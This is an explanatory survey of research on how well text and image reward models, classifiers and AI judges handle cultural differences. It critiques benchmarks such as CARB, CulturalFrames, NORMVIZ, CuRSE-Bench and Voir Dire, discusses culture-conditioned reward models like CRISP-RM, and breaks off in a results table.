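*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can recognise a culturally appropriate answer. Each of its 8,576 items has a prompt and four answers, one of which is right. The model passes if it picks that answer, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The items cover ten cultures, which the benchmark labels by language. "Spanish" covers Spain and Mexico, for example, and "Arabic" covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

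| Domain | Items | Source of the prompts | What the right answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 2,080 | Two collections of facts about customs | States the local custom correctly |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey | Agrees with the country's survey figure |
| Safety | 2,000 | Datasets of toxic text | Responds without joining in the abuse |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms and proverbs | Uses or explains the expression correctly |

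One item is a multiple-choice question about etiquette in China. The right answer is that people there see tipping as demeaning, because it is something a superior does to an inferior. Two of the wrong answers describe tipping as a normal way to reward good service, as an American might expect.

For most items, language models wrote the right answers using a reference text about the relevant culture. To get wrong answers, the team gave the models a text about a different culture, such as American or Mexican material for a question about China. Many wrong answers are therefore true of another culture, so a reward model has to match each answer to the culture in the question.

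Much of CARB therefore tests knowledge rather than preference, and so did the human checks. Students read the source material to learn about the culture, then judged whether a right answer was appropriate and whether a wrong one was false. No one asked people in China which answer they would prefer to receive. The students agreed with each other 72% of the time on the right answers and 81% on the wrong ones.

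The values items come closer to measuring preference. In one, the chatbot must play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agree that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The survey figure for Japan is 8. The right answer gives about 8 and praises high-speed trains and medical equipment. Two of the three wrong answers give 1, one of them because the speaker thinks technology has cut people off from nature, and the third complains about modern life without giving a number. Some people in Japan surely share that speaker's view of technology and nature, but a reward model fails the item if it scores that answer highest. The item rewards knowing the typical opinion without accounting for how opinion divides.

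Qwen3-235B, a generative judge, had the highest average score, 76.5%. Generative judges held seven of the top ten places, and the best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came fifth with 73.0%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better. Qwen3-235B wrote some of the answers in the benchmark, which could have helped it if it tends to score its own style higher. Values were the hardest domain for every type of model, and safety was consistently easy.

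Qwen3-235B scored 79.8% in Thai and 71.5% in English, although Zhang and colleagues report that models did better in languages with more training data. Its three lowest scores were in Arabic, English and Spanish, where it averaged about 71%, compared with 79% in the other seven languages. CARB has twice as many items about values in these three languages as in each of the others, so values make up 39% of their items instead of 24%. If a judge scores 30 points lower on values than on everything else, the larger share of values items alone lowers its total by 4.4 points, or about half the gap. CARB's totals by language are therefore a poor guide to which cultures a model knows best.

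### Changing the content or the surface

A reward model can pick the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, it might choose "In Japan, a set of five plates is a safe present" because the sentence mentions Japan. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues edited right answers in four ways and measured how the scores changed.

- Changing the cultural content turns "five" into "four" and keeps "In Japan".
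- Removing the label deletes "In Japan".
- Changing the language translates the sentence into, say, Spanish.
- Rephrasing says the same thing in other words.

A model that has learned the custom should respond strongly to the first edit, which changes the content, and weakly to the others, which change only the surface. The test used 100 everyday-knowledge items in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and covered five scalar reward models and five generative judges. For the judges, the response was the change in the probability that the judge itself would generate the answer. One scalar model and two judges responded mainly to the content. The other seven models responded more to the surface edits and also scored lower on CARB.

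This is good evidence that weaker models often overlook the cultural content of an answer, but a model is not always wrong to change its score after a surface edit. A user who asks a question in Chinese has reason to dislike an answer in Spanish. Removing "In Japan" makes the advice about plates vague, and the researchers acknowledge that removing the country label can make an answer less clear. Rephrasing is the only surface edit that should make no difference, and it had the smallest effect.

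The content edits can be questionable too. In one example, the original answer says Chinese people value collectivism and family ties, and the edited answer says they value individualism and personal space. A model passes if it scores the original much higher. A model that had only learned a common generalisation about China, which many people there may not recognise in themselves, would also pass.

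### From CARB scores to a chatbot's answers

Developers care about a reward model's benchmark score mainly because it may predict how well a chatbot will do when the reward model is used to select its answers or train it. Zhang and colleagues had four language models write 16 answers to each prompt in three cultural tests, and had each of 20 reward models pick one. They then compared the reward models' ranking on CARB with their ranking by the quality of the chosen answers. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 across the 12 combinations of language model and test. OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model, which had matched PRISM participants best, came 19th of the 20 on CARB, so a reward model can evidently resemble a population's spread of opinion without much knowledge of cultures.

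In a second experiment, the team trained one language model with each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' results on two cultural tests, while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark of general ability, explained less than 10%.

The second figure depends heavily on one reward model, which scored 31% on M-RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Without that model, M-RewardBench would explain about 35% of the variation on one test and 23% on the other, judging from the published scores. CARB still predicts better, but general ability matters more than the original comparison suggests.

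The cultural tests mostly measure knowledge as well. One marks factual answers as correct or incorrect, and in the other two, GPT-4o rated answers using a reference answer. A reward model that does well on CARB can therefore help a chatbot give accurate answers about a culture, but people from that culture may not like the chatbot's answers better.

### Translation and taste

M-RewardBench (Gureja and colleagues, 2025) consists of about 2,870 items from RewardBench, an English benchmark for reward models, translated into 23 languages. These items cover chat, safety and reasoning, and a further part tests translation. Because the same question appears in every language, researchers can check whether a model's choice changes when only the language does. Gureja and colleagues found that the choice often changes, and that models generally do worse outside English.

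If a reward model prefers a different answer after a question is translated, that is plainly an error when the question is about arithmetic or computer code, but it might not be when the question is about presents. Suppose an English item asks what to give new neighbours, and four plates is labelled a better answer than five. A reward model that chose five plates in the Japanese version would lose a point, though a Japanese host would probably also choose five. The translated benchmark keeps the English label and so assumes that the better answer is the same everywhere.

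Language is a poor stand-in for culture in tests such as M-RewardBench. A question in Japanese can be about computer code, and one in English can be about a couple in Osaka. People in Spain and Mexico can also judge the same Spanish answer differently. Good results on M-RewardBench show that a model can apply much the same standard in many languages. That is useful, but a model of cultural variation sometimes needs to apply different standards.

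WritingPreferenceBench (2025) tests taste more directly, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. Both texts in a pair are competent, so a model can't succeed by spotting errors. Standard reward models agreed with the human choice 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%.

The second result shows that the labels follow patterns a model can detect, so inconsistent readers don't fully explain the first result. It doesn't show how far taste differs between cultures. Measuring that would require English-speaking and Chinese readers to judge translations of the same texts.

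### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model is usually built from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and some of its values seem to come from that earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

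To see whether this held more widely, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (pursuing one's own goals) or communion (forming and keeping relationships). Across 54 versions of the questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

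Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. Even with that much data, a gap remained for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma. A gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

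These experiments compare base models, not cultures. American companies made both Llama and Gemma, so the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" is not one between American and Asian values. One-word answers are also very different from the advice that chatbots give. Still, the results help explain where a reward model's tendencies come from when the labels don't settle a question. For example, labels can't show a preference about faith if every candidate answer is secular. Data about a particular culture are often too scarce to change these tendencies much. Zhang and colleagues obtained 11,865 preference pairs from CARE, the dataset of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese questions, while Christian and colleagues needed 100,000 for a single contrast in values.

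The base model may also affect how a reward model treats languages. When Zhang and colleagues translated answers into ten languages, a reward model built on Qwen scored them most consistently for questions in Chinese, while models built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the languages in the pretraining data.

### Knowledge, annotators or the single score

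Having only one score causes hardly any of the failures on CARB. In almost every item, the prompt's content or language indicates the culture, so the items don't require opposite rankings of the same answers to the same prompt. A culture-blind model could in principle get them all right. Its mistakes must come from what it doesn't know or fails to use, and training can correct many of them. For example, Think-as-Locals, a training method from the CARB paper, raised a small judge's score in three languages from 62.6% to 78.8%. The poor results on WritingPreferenceBench also have a cause other than the single score, since reasoning models did much better while still giving one verdict per pair.

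Opinion surveys are different because the input doesn't say whose opinion the model should give. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another answer yes to a question. A model that gives yes a 60% share has an alignment of 0.8 with each group. It can match one group better only by matching the other worse, and the two alignments can't add up to more than 1.6. This loss comes from having a single score, and more knowledge would not remove it. Which group loses more depends on the training labels and the base model.

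The annotators' influence is the hardest to measure, because reward models usually differ in their annotators, base models and training methods all at once. Christian and colleagues held the base model and method fixed while changing the preference dataset, and found that this made little difference to the contrast between agency and communion. But they compared two general-purpose datasets rather than labels from different cultures. A direct test would train the same base model several times on the same pairs of answers, each time with labels from a different country, and compare the resulting scores.

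## How image classifiers and reward models judge across cultures

Developers use reward models and classifiers with image generators much as they do with chatbots. Cultural differences are harder to avoid in pictures, because pictures have to show details that text can leave out. For example, a chatbot can recommend "a set of plates" as a gift without saying how many, but a picture of the gift shows a particular number.

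### Two early designs

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first general-purpose reward model for generated images. The team took prompts that people had typed into an image generator, each with four to nine of the resulting pictures. An annotator ranked the pictures for each prompt, and the team split the rankings into 136,892 preference pairs and fitted a single score to them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

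The annotators came through a professional annotation company, and nearly all had a college-level education. The team tested candidates and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators. This kind of screening excludes careful people whose taste differs from the researchers', as well as careless ones. Only one annotator ranked the pictures for each prompt, though an inspector checked the work.

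The instructions suggest that the annotators worked in Chinese. Prompts came with a machine translation into Chinese, and annotators who did not recognise a reference to Western culture could look it up or ignore it. According to the FAQ, nudity is common in art but often considered inappropriate, especially in a Chinese setting. Annotators were to allow it in art but count it as sexual content in pictures of real people.

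The instructions also list examples of unrealistic pictures, including a Spider-Man with more than two legs, a unicorn with several horns, and a person eating noodles by hand. The first two get the subject's body wrong, but the third only breaks a rule of table manners. An annotator who followed the instructions would mark all three as the same kind of error, and the reward model would learn to treat eating noodles by hand like an error in anatomy.

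On prompts held out from training, ImageReward picked the same picture as the annotator 65.1% of the time. In a separate check, two annotators agreed with each other about 65% of the time, so the model predicted an annotator's choices roughly as well as another annotator did. Xu and colleagues then used ImageReward to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and people preferred the trained version's pictures in 59% of comparisons. They acknowledge that a single reward model does not represent "the multiplicity of human aesthetics" and suggest training several.

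Even several reward models would still depend on the images that generators produce. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* that generators pictured a value such as success in the equivalent of about 3.5 equally common situations, compared with 15.2 in people's own lists. Annotators may therefore never see the depiction they would have chosen.

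The other early design, Q16, is a classifier that Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) presented in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. They built it for people who publish image datasets, because nobody can check a million pictures by hand to answer Question 16 on a standard form, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety.

Q16's labels come from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 2,941 photographs created for research in moral psychology. The 2,716 participants rated the photographs on eight scales, including moral wrongness. They made more than 820,000 judgements, or about 35 per photograph on each scale. Schramowski and colleagues labelled photographs with an average moral rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and used those above 3.5 as counterexamples. They left out the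 1,267 in between, or 43% of the collection.

The classifier uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. Schramowski and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and learned two new lists, $z_1$ for inappropriate pictures and $z_0$ for the rest. If $s$ is the similarity between two lists, the classifier computes

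$$P(\text{inappropriate}\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,z_1)-s(x,z_0)\big).$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but it compares one picture with two fixed standards, $z_1$ and $z_0$, instead of two pictures with each other. The standards are the same for every viewer.

Q16 classified 96.3% of held-out photographs correctly, but the tests excluded the 43% with average ratings near the middle of the scale. Photographs that divide people would tend to fall in that group. If half the raters give a photograph 1 and the other half give it 5, its average is 3, the same as if everyone had found it neutral. The high accuracy therefore applies to photographs on which the raters leaned clearly one way.

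Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the 2,716 participants, and they advise against deleting pictures without human review. When they ran it on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million pictures of objects and animals, it flagged 40,501. The most common objects in the flagged pictures were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, which may be acceptable in a dataset that teaches a model to recognise objects.

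### Whether a picture fits its culture

A picture can be attractive and harmless but still misrepresent a culture. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested four image generators with 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Three citizens of the relevant country, who were born there and spent most of their childhood there, rated each of the 3,637 pictures.

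The ratings distinguish explicit from implicit expectations. If a prompt asks for a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, the couple is an explicit expectation because the prompt mentions it. A sacred fire and a priest are implicit expectations because people who know such weddings would expect to see them, even though the prompt does not mention them. Annotators rated how well the picture matched the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. If they gave less than 1, they said whether the unmet expectations were explicit, implicit or both.

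Annotators gave less than full marks 44% of the time. About half of these ratings reported only an explicit problem, 31% only an implicit one (a missing or wrong detail that the prompt had never mentioned) and 18% both. Roughly one in five of all ratings therefore reported an implicit problem, which a metric that checks a picture only against the words of the prompt would miss.

About two thirds of the comments in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit problems, compared with about a third in Japan and Iran. Annotators in Asian countries also tended to give lower scores on several criteria. These comparisons cannot show whether the annotators have different standards, because each country's annotators saw different pictures, and the generators may be worse at Iranian scenes than at Canadian ones.

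Annotators from the same country did not agree closely either. Their agreement was 0.32 on how well the image matched the prompt, 0.28 on image quality and 0.36 on the overall score. Nayak and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to recruiting at least 25 annotators per country, which brings in more views than a small team would.

The researchers then compared the ratings with the scores of several automatic metrics. The best were VIEScore, a generative judge that uses GPT-4o, and UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on general judgements of images and text. The table shows how closely the scores from both metrics followed the human ratings. It also includes results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model UnifiedReward was trained from.

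| Compared with human ratings | Match with prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.42 |

These figures are rank correlations. A model could score higher than the human figure in the last row. Suppose each person's rating combines an opinion shared with compatriots and a personal one. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.38, a model that predicted the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with either person's ratings at $\sqrt{0.38}$, or about 0.62. The best metrics come close to the human figure but reach only about half of 0.62.

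The difference between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and UnifiedReward is encouraging because UnifiedReward's training did not target cultural scenes. Some of what looks like cultural failure is evidently a general weakness at judging pictures. But training on human preferences does not always help. HPSv2, an older reward model trained on people's choices between images, had a relatively low overall score, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that its annotators and prompts were not diverse enough.

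Four language models rated how well VIEScore's explanations of its scores matched the annotators' complaints, giving an average of 2.19 out of 5. When the researchers gave VIEScore the guidelines they had written for the annotators, its correlation with the ratings of prompt match rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. The guidelines say to look for unstated expectations, which may help little if the model has not learned what those expectations are.

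A reward model published in July 2026 was trained directly on CulturalFrames. It starts from Phi-3.5-vision, a small model that processes text and images, and adds a scoring layer that outputs one number. To help the model capture cultural details, the developers added text to the input that directs it to unstated cultural expectations. They also gave the scoring layer access to an early representation of the image, because later layers can lose fine details.

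The developers used 3,323 pairs of pictures from CulturalFrames to train the model, holding some out for testing. The model picked the picture that people preferred 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, the best existing metric they tried, and 72.5% for GPT-4o. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.53. The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because only it had trained on pairs from the same source. The developers also included only pairs with a clear preference, so the result does not cover pictures that people from the country found about equally good.

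Without the added text, accuracy fell to 74.7%. This drop probably overstates how much the text matters, because the developers removed it only during testing, after the model had learned to rely on it. Without the link to the early representation, accuracy was still 81.1%.

The model can often identify the country from the prompt, for example when the prompt asks for friends eating feijoada in a Brazilian home. The developers report a single accuracy of 83.5% for all ten countries, so the model could be much less accurate for one of them. As with CARB, success does not show that one score can satisfy cultures that disagree, because only Brazilians judged the Brazilian home and only Iranians judged the Iranian one.

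### Norms that a picture follows or breaks

NORMVIZ, the source of the koi plate example, tests whether a model can recognise a norm from what people in a picture are doing. The pictures in each of its 3,272 pairs differ in one relevant detail, such as whether there are four fish or three. Given the country, the model must label the behaviour in each picture as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral there. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly.

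The test is strict because the two pictures in a pair always have different labels, so a model that gives both the same answer gets no credit. Random guessing would get 11% of pairs right. Yerukola and colleagues tested 21 models, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3%. GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions to test whether the models' errors came from missing the relevant detail or from gaps in their knowledge of the norm. GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%, so it had missed much of what was in the pictures. But it still failed on more than half the pairs, even with the events described in words. The researchers conclude that judging behaviour against local norms is the hardest part. The 45.3% may overstate the model's ability, since a description can draw attention to the detail that matters.

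Models were worst at recognising offence. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, three leading models scored 58 to 67 for culturally significant behaviour but 14 to 54 for inappropriate behaviour. A reward model that misses a welcome custom gives a good picture too little credit, but missing an insult is more serious because it may teach a generator to produce more insulting pictures.

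Yerukola and colleagues then created 64,000 training pictures with labels and written explanations. They took the norms from a database of cultural knowledge extracted from the web and removed those that appeared in the test. Training on these pictures raised the score of Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model, from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's score. The 8B version's score rose from 19.6% to 26.7%.

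The 4B model's biggest gains, of 15 to 25 percentage points, were in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. Argentina's score fell by 11.5 points, the only decline among the 16 countries this single model served, even though every question named the country and the training set nearly doubled the model's average score. The cause is unclear, but the decline shows why a developer should check each country separately.

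The labels also simplify what people in each country think, because the researchers kept a pair only if a majority of its three annotators from that country agreed on the labels. They also checked picture quality and whether both pictures concerned the same norm. Fewer than four in ten of the 8,456 candidate pairs remained.

Some contested norms disappear from the test because the three annotators give three different labels, and others because the researchers dropped pairs in which both pictures had the same label. Suppose most Japanese annotators no longer mind the number four. They would label the plates with three and four fish as neutral, and the pair would be dropped, even if a large minority would still take offence. Recognising the taboo would not raise a model's score.

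A test can also keep a contested norm but lose the disagreement about it. Suppose 60% of people in a country find a gesture inappropriate and 40% find it neutral, while everyone finds the other picture in the pair neutral. If three annotators are drawn at random, the majority will say "inappropriate" 65% of the time. The test then records only that label and counts "neutral" as a mistake, although 40% of the country would give that answer. The other 35% of the time, the majority says "neutral" for both pictures and the pair drops out.

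### Harm that only some viewers recognise

Some scenes look ordinary to most people but are insulting or threatening to those who know a particular symbol or history. A safety classifier that applies one standard everywhere, as Q16 does, may let these scenes through. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this harm an AI judge misses without being told which culture to consider.

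The test has 10,709 items that carry a harmful meaning in one of six regions, and 2,648 control items whose harm anyone can recognise. Seven judges scored each item from 0 to 10 for a specified kind of harm, using written descriptions of the scenes rather than finished pictures. All seven used the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B. Six had a persona, with instructions to judge as an anthropologist of one region and notes on its history and norms. The seventh, the culture-blind judge, had no persona.

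For the culture-specific items, the persona for the relevant region gave an average score of 7.74 and the culture-blind judge gave 6.92, a gap of 0.82. For the control items, the gap was −0.02, so personas did not make the judge harsher in general. The gap was widest for content such as political, hateful and religious material, and close to zero or negative for fraud and self-harm. Because every judge was told which kind of harm to look for, Jang and colleagues think a judge without this hint would miss more.

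Part of the gap may come from the persona's wording, which encourages the judge to look for hidden meanings, rather than from knowledge of the culture. The controls do not fully test for this, because their harm is plainly visible and a judge that looks harder will find little more. To separate the effects of wording and knowledge, the researchers kept the East Asian persona and changed only its notes. The average score was 7.67 with notes on East Asia, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with notes on Europe.

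The wrong notes lowered scores, but the right notes added only 0.22 points to what the persona scored without them. That is much less than the overall gap of 0.82, although the larger figure covers all six regions. Some of the difference probably comes from the persona prompting the model to use knowledge it already had, and some from the encouragement to search for hidden meanings.

The size of the gap also depends on the language model. When the researchers repeated the East Asian part with eight other models, the gap ranged from 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.82 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.4 the gap was 0.40, but the same persona also raised control items' scores by 0.20, so half of the apparent gain may be general harshness. All but one of the eight models showed a positive gap that was larger for culture-specific items than for controls, so this pattern is better established than the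 exact size of the gap.

Native speakers confirmed that every culture-specific item was harmful in its setting, which is good evidence that the culture-blind judge's lower scores were a mistake. The main difficulty is that the 7.74 came from an AI persona, and people from the region might have given an average of 5 or 9. DIVE, by contrast, collected its harm scores from people. A single persona also had to represent a whole region, ignoring differences between, say, Japanese and Chinese viewers, or between young and old ones.

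Every item in the test is harmful, so a judge is never penalised for scoring too high. A working filter also has to let harmless pictures through, and a persona that flags hidden insults everywhere would be useless as one. The closest check is a comparison between personas, each of which scored its own region's items 0.58 to 1.35 points higher than the others did. Jang and colleagues found that a culture-blind judge can also score too high. On an older safety test, it gave items about health advice an average of 6.8, while personas for three regions gave them between 3.2 and 4.1.

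Like Yerukola and colleagues, the team dropped symbols and practices whose harmful meaning was disputed or depended strongly on context. CuRSE-Bench can therefore show that a judge fails to detect harm that reviewers from the region agree on, but not how a judge should score a picture that offends some people in the region and seems harmless to others there.

### The same pictures before American and Chinese raters

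To test whether one judge can satisfy two cultures, researchers need people from both to rate the same pictures. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jury Duty* with Voir Dire, a set of 626 generated pictures, half showing American food, fashion or architecture and half showing mainland Chinese counterparts. Each picture comes with a question that calls for an evaluation rather than a fact. A convenience-store meal, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but can suggest freshness and reliability to people in mainland China.

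Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.86 within the American group and 0.74 within the Chinese group, far higher than in CulturalFrames. But the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and the averages differed by 1.77 points on a typical item. The groups agreed on which culture each picture came from, so failure to recognise the subject does not explain the difference.

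The overall correlation of −0.12 is negative largely because Americans rated American pictures 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones on average, while the Chinese annotators rated American pictures 0.85 points lower. Within smaller categories, such as Chinese food, the two groups agreed slightly about which pictures deserved higher ratings, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.39. The results do not show that Americans and Chinese people generally have opposite tastes, because Lee and colleagues wrote the questions so that people from the two cultures might plausibly disagree, and five people cannot represent a country.

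As with the opinion surveys, a single score cannot match two groups that disagree, and these ratings show how much error that causes. Suppose Americans give a picture an average of $u$ and Chinese annotators give it $c$. For any rating $s$ that a judge might give,

$$|s-u|+|s-c|\ \ge\ |u-c|.$$

If a judge gives both groups the same rating, its average errors for the two groups must add up to at least 1.77 points, because the groups' own ratings differ by that much on average. Lee and colleagues tested six models, three American (including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) and three Chinese (including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6). The models' average error was 1.37 points for the American group and 1.03 for the Chinese group, or 2.40 in total. A better judge that still gave both groups the same rating could remove at most 0.63 points of that total, just over a quarter.

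### Why the judges seemed to side with the Chinese raters

The judges came closer to the Chinese annotators overall, which is surprising because researchers often find that language models reflect American views. Much of the reason is that the judges avoided low ratings. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2. The Americans gave 213 items an average rating of 2 or less, but the judges rated those items that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

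Suppose American annotators give a picture of a Chinese convenience-store meal a 2 and Chinese annotators give it a 4. A judge model that never scores below 3 gives it a 3.5, which is 1.5 points from the American score and 0.5 from the Chinese score. This looks like agreement with the Chinese annotators, but the model would have given almost anything a 3.5. If the two groups' scores had been swapped, the same 3.5 would have looked like agreement with the Americans.

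Whether the six models appear to favor Chinese or American preferences overall depends on which items the researchers chose. Voir Dire has many Chinese pictures that the Chinese annotators rated high and the Americans rated low. On those pictures, the models' average error was 1.83 against the American ratings and 0.94 against the Chinese ratings. On American pictures, which the Americans rated higher than the Chinese did, the errors were 0.87 and 1.10. In both cases, the models were closer to the group that gave higher ratings, so a different set of contested items could make them look pro-American overall.

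Lee and colleagues tried to correct the lean by telling the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person. They measured the result on a scale from −1 (the Chinese annotators' average) to +1 (the Americans' average). On Chinese pictures, the judges scored −0.35 across all the ordinary prompts and −0.20 with an American persona. For the convenience-store meal, that is equivalent to moving from about 3.35 to 3.2, while the Americans' rating is 2. Only Llama 4 Scout ended up closer to the Americans than to the Chinese, at just +0.13.

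The researchers conclude that the judges avoid low ratings and, separately, default to one culture's norms. They argue that the lean towards that culture remains after a persona partly corrects the ratings. But the correction was small. Even with the most effective American persona, the judges gave a 1 or 2 to only 22% to 27% of the items that Americans rated that low. The remaining shortage of low ratings could explain much of the remaining lean, and the results for American pictures fit this simpler explanation. A better test would use Chinese pictures that the Chinese annotators disliked and the Americans liked. On those pictures, a judge that merely avoids low ratings would be closer to the Americans, while one that favours Chinese norms would still be closer to the Chinese.

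A model's country of origin made little difference. All six models were closer to the Chinese annotators on Chinese pictures, though this tendency was about 0.10 points weaker in the American models. A developer could not have gotten an American or a Chinese point of view just by choosing a model from that country.

Lee and colleagues also showed the judges five example pictures before each item, one for each rating from 1 to 5, with all five ratings taken from one group of annotators. Although the examples should have made it clear that low ratings were allowed, the share of 1s and 2s for Chinese pictures stayed the same or fell slightly, and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judges moved further towards the Chinese average, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The results were almost the same whether the example ratings came from American or Chinese annotators, so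 the judges were evidently not learning either group's taste from them.

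## One model that is told which culture to judge for

The argument that no culture-blind score can represent two cultures that disagree depends on the culture being missing from the model's input. A culture-conditioned model, $r(x,y,c)$, receives it as $c$. Take the earlier case in which 80% of Japanese annotators and 35% of American annotators choose the five plates over the four. The Bradley-Terry formula then requires

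$$r(x,\text{five},\text{Japan})-r(x,\text{four},\text{Japan})\approx 1.4,$$
$$r(x,\text{five},\text{US})-r(x,\text{four},\text{US})\approx -0.6.$$

The two equations share no scores, so they cannot contradict each other, and one model can match both majorities and both percentages. But training still pools everyone's labels within each culture, so the 20% of Japanese annotators who prefer the four plates are now outnumbered in the pool, as a whole minority culture was before.

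### Three conditions for the culture input to work

It helps to split the score into parts:

$$r(x,y,c)=g(x,y)+b(c)+h(x,y,c).$$

Here $g$ is the part of the score that all cultures share, $b$ raises or lowers every score for a culture by the same amount, and $h$ is the culture's reaction to this output. When the model compares two outputs for one culture, $b$ cancels, so only $h$ can make the ranking differ between cultures.

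The model therefore needs enough data from each culture to learn $h$. With 5,000 preference pairs from each of ten cultures, the model can learn $g$ from all 50,000 pairs, but it has only 5,000 from which to learn what is distinctive about any one culture.

The model also has to use $c$, and training does not guarantee that it will. Suppose Japanese annotators label only prompts in Japanese, and Americans only prompts in English. The model can then tell the cultures apart by language and fit the data perfectly while ignoring $c$. It might apply American standards when asked to judge an English prompt for Japan. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that preference models sometimes ignored context added to their input, and that training on pairs whose correct ranking reverses when the context changes helped greatly. The equivalent for cultures is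 to have people from several countries label the same pairs, including pairs on which they disagree.

A developer can test for the problem by changing only the context. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with models that see examples of a person's past choices. It reverses some of those choices, so that the person should now prefer the other answer, and counts how often the model's verdict changes. For culture, the equivalent is to replace "Japan" with "United States" and change nothing else. The verdict should change for the plates but not for an arithmetic problem.

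Finally, the conditioned model needs the right culture label. Suppose half the users are Japanese and half American, with the preferences above. With the right label, the model agrees with an individual user's choice 72.5% of the time on average. With the wrong label it agrees 27.5% of the time, and a culture-blind model that always ranks the five plates first agrees 57.5% of the time. The conditioned model therefore does better than the blind one only if the label is right more than two thirds of the time.

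### CRISP-RM: from written norms to a score

CRISP-RM (Yuan et al., September 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to build a single reward model that is told which culture to judge for. Of its 1,636 norms, 734 came from a quiz about cultures, 177 from a test about food customs, and 725 from a dataset that already stated them as rules. For each norm, GPT-5.5 devised up to three settings that differed in time, place or the relationships between people, then wrote a scene and a question for each setting.

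Another instance of GPT-5.5 tried to answer without seeing the norm. A third instance, which could see the norm, checked whether the scene contained enough clues and whether it revealed the norm. The team revised scenes that failed and discarded those that still failed after five rounds. The team used 3,521 of the final 4,192 scenes for training and 222 for its own test, NormCompass.

Ten language models answered the questions, and the team generated further answers of deliberately varied quality. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers, and the team then kept at most eight preference pairs per question. The larger of the two reward models has 4 billion parameters. It receives the culture, the scene, the question and the answer, but not the norm, so it must have learned which norm applies.

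When choosing among 16 answers on NormCompass, the small CRISP-RM averaged 3.92, slightly more than the 3.83 of the best general reward model tested, which has 70 billion parameters. A second test, *CultureForest* (2026), ties each question to three norms, and a separate AI checker decides whether an answer satisfies, violates or does not address each one. CRISP-RM's choices scored 60.2 and random picks 56.9. All seven general reward models did worse than random, and each did worse when choosing among 16 answers than among eight. On these questions, the general models seem to slightly prefer answers that follow the norms less well.

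Policy training made the difference much larger. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, before and after training with different rewards. "Skywork" is a general reward model of the same size as CRISP-RM. "CuSiR" combines a Llama judge's scores for culture, social behaviour and politeness. The last row adds the classifier that checks whether an answer and its explanation are grounded in the norm.

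| Reward used in training | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.27 | 56.2 |
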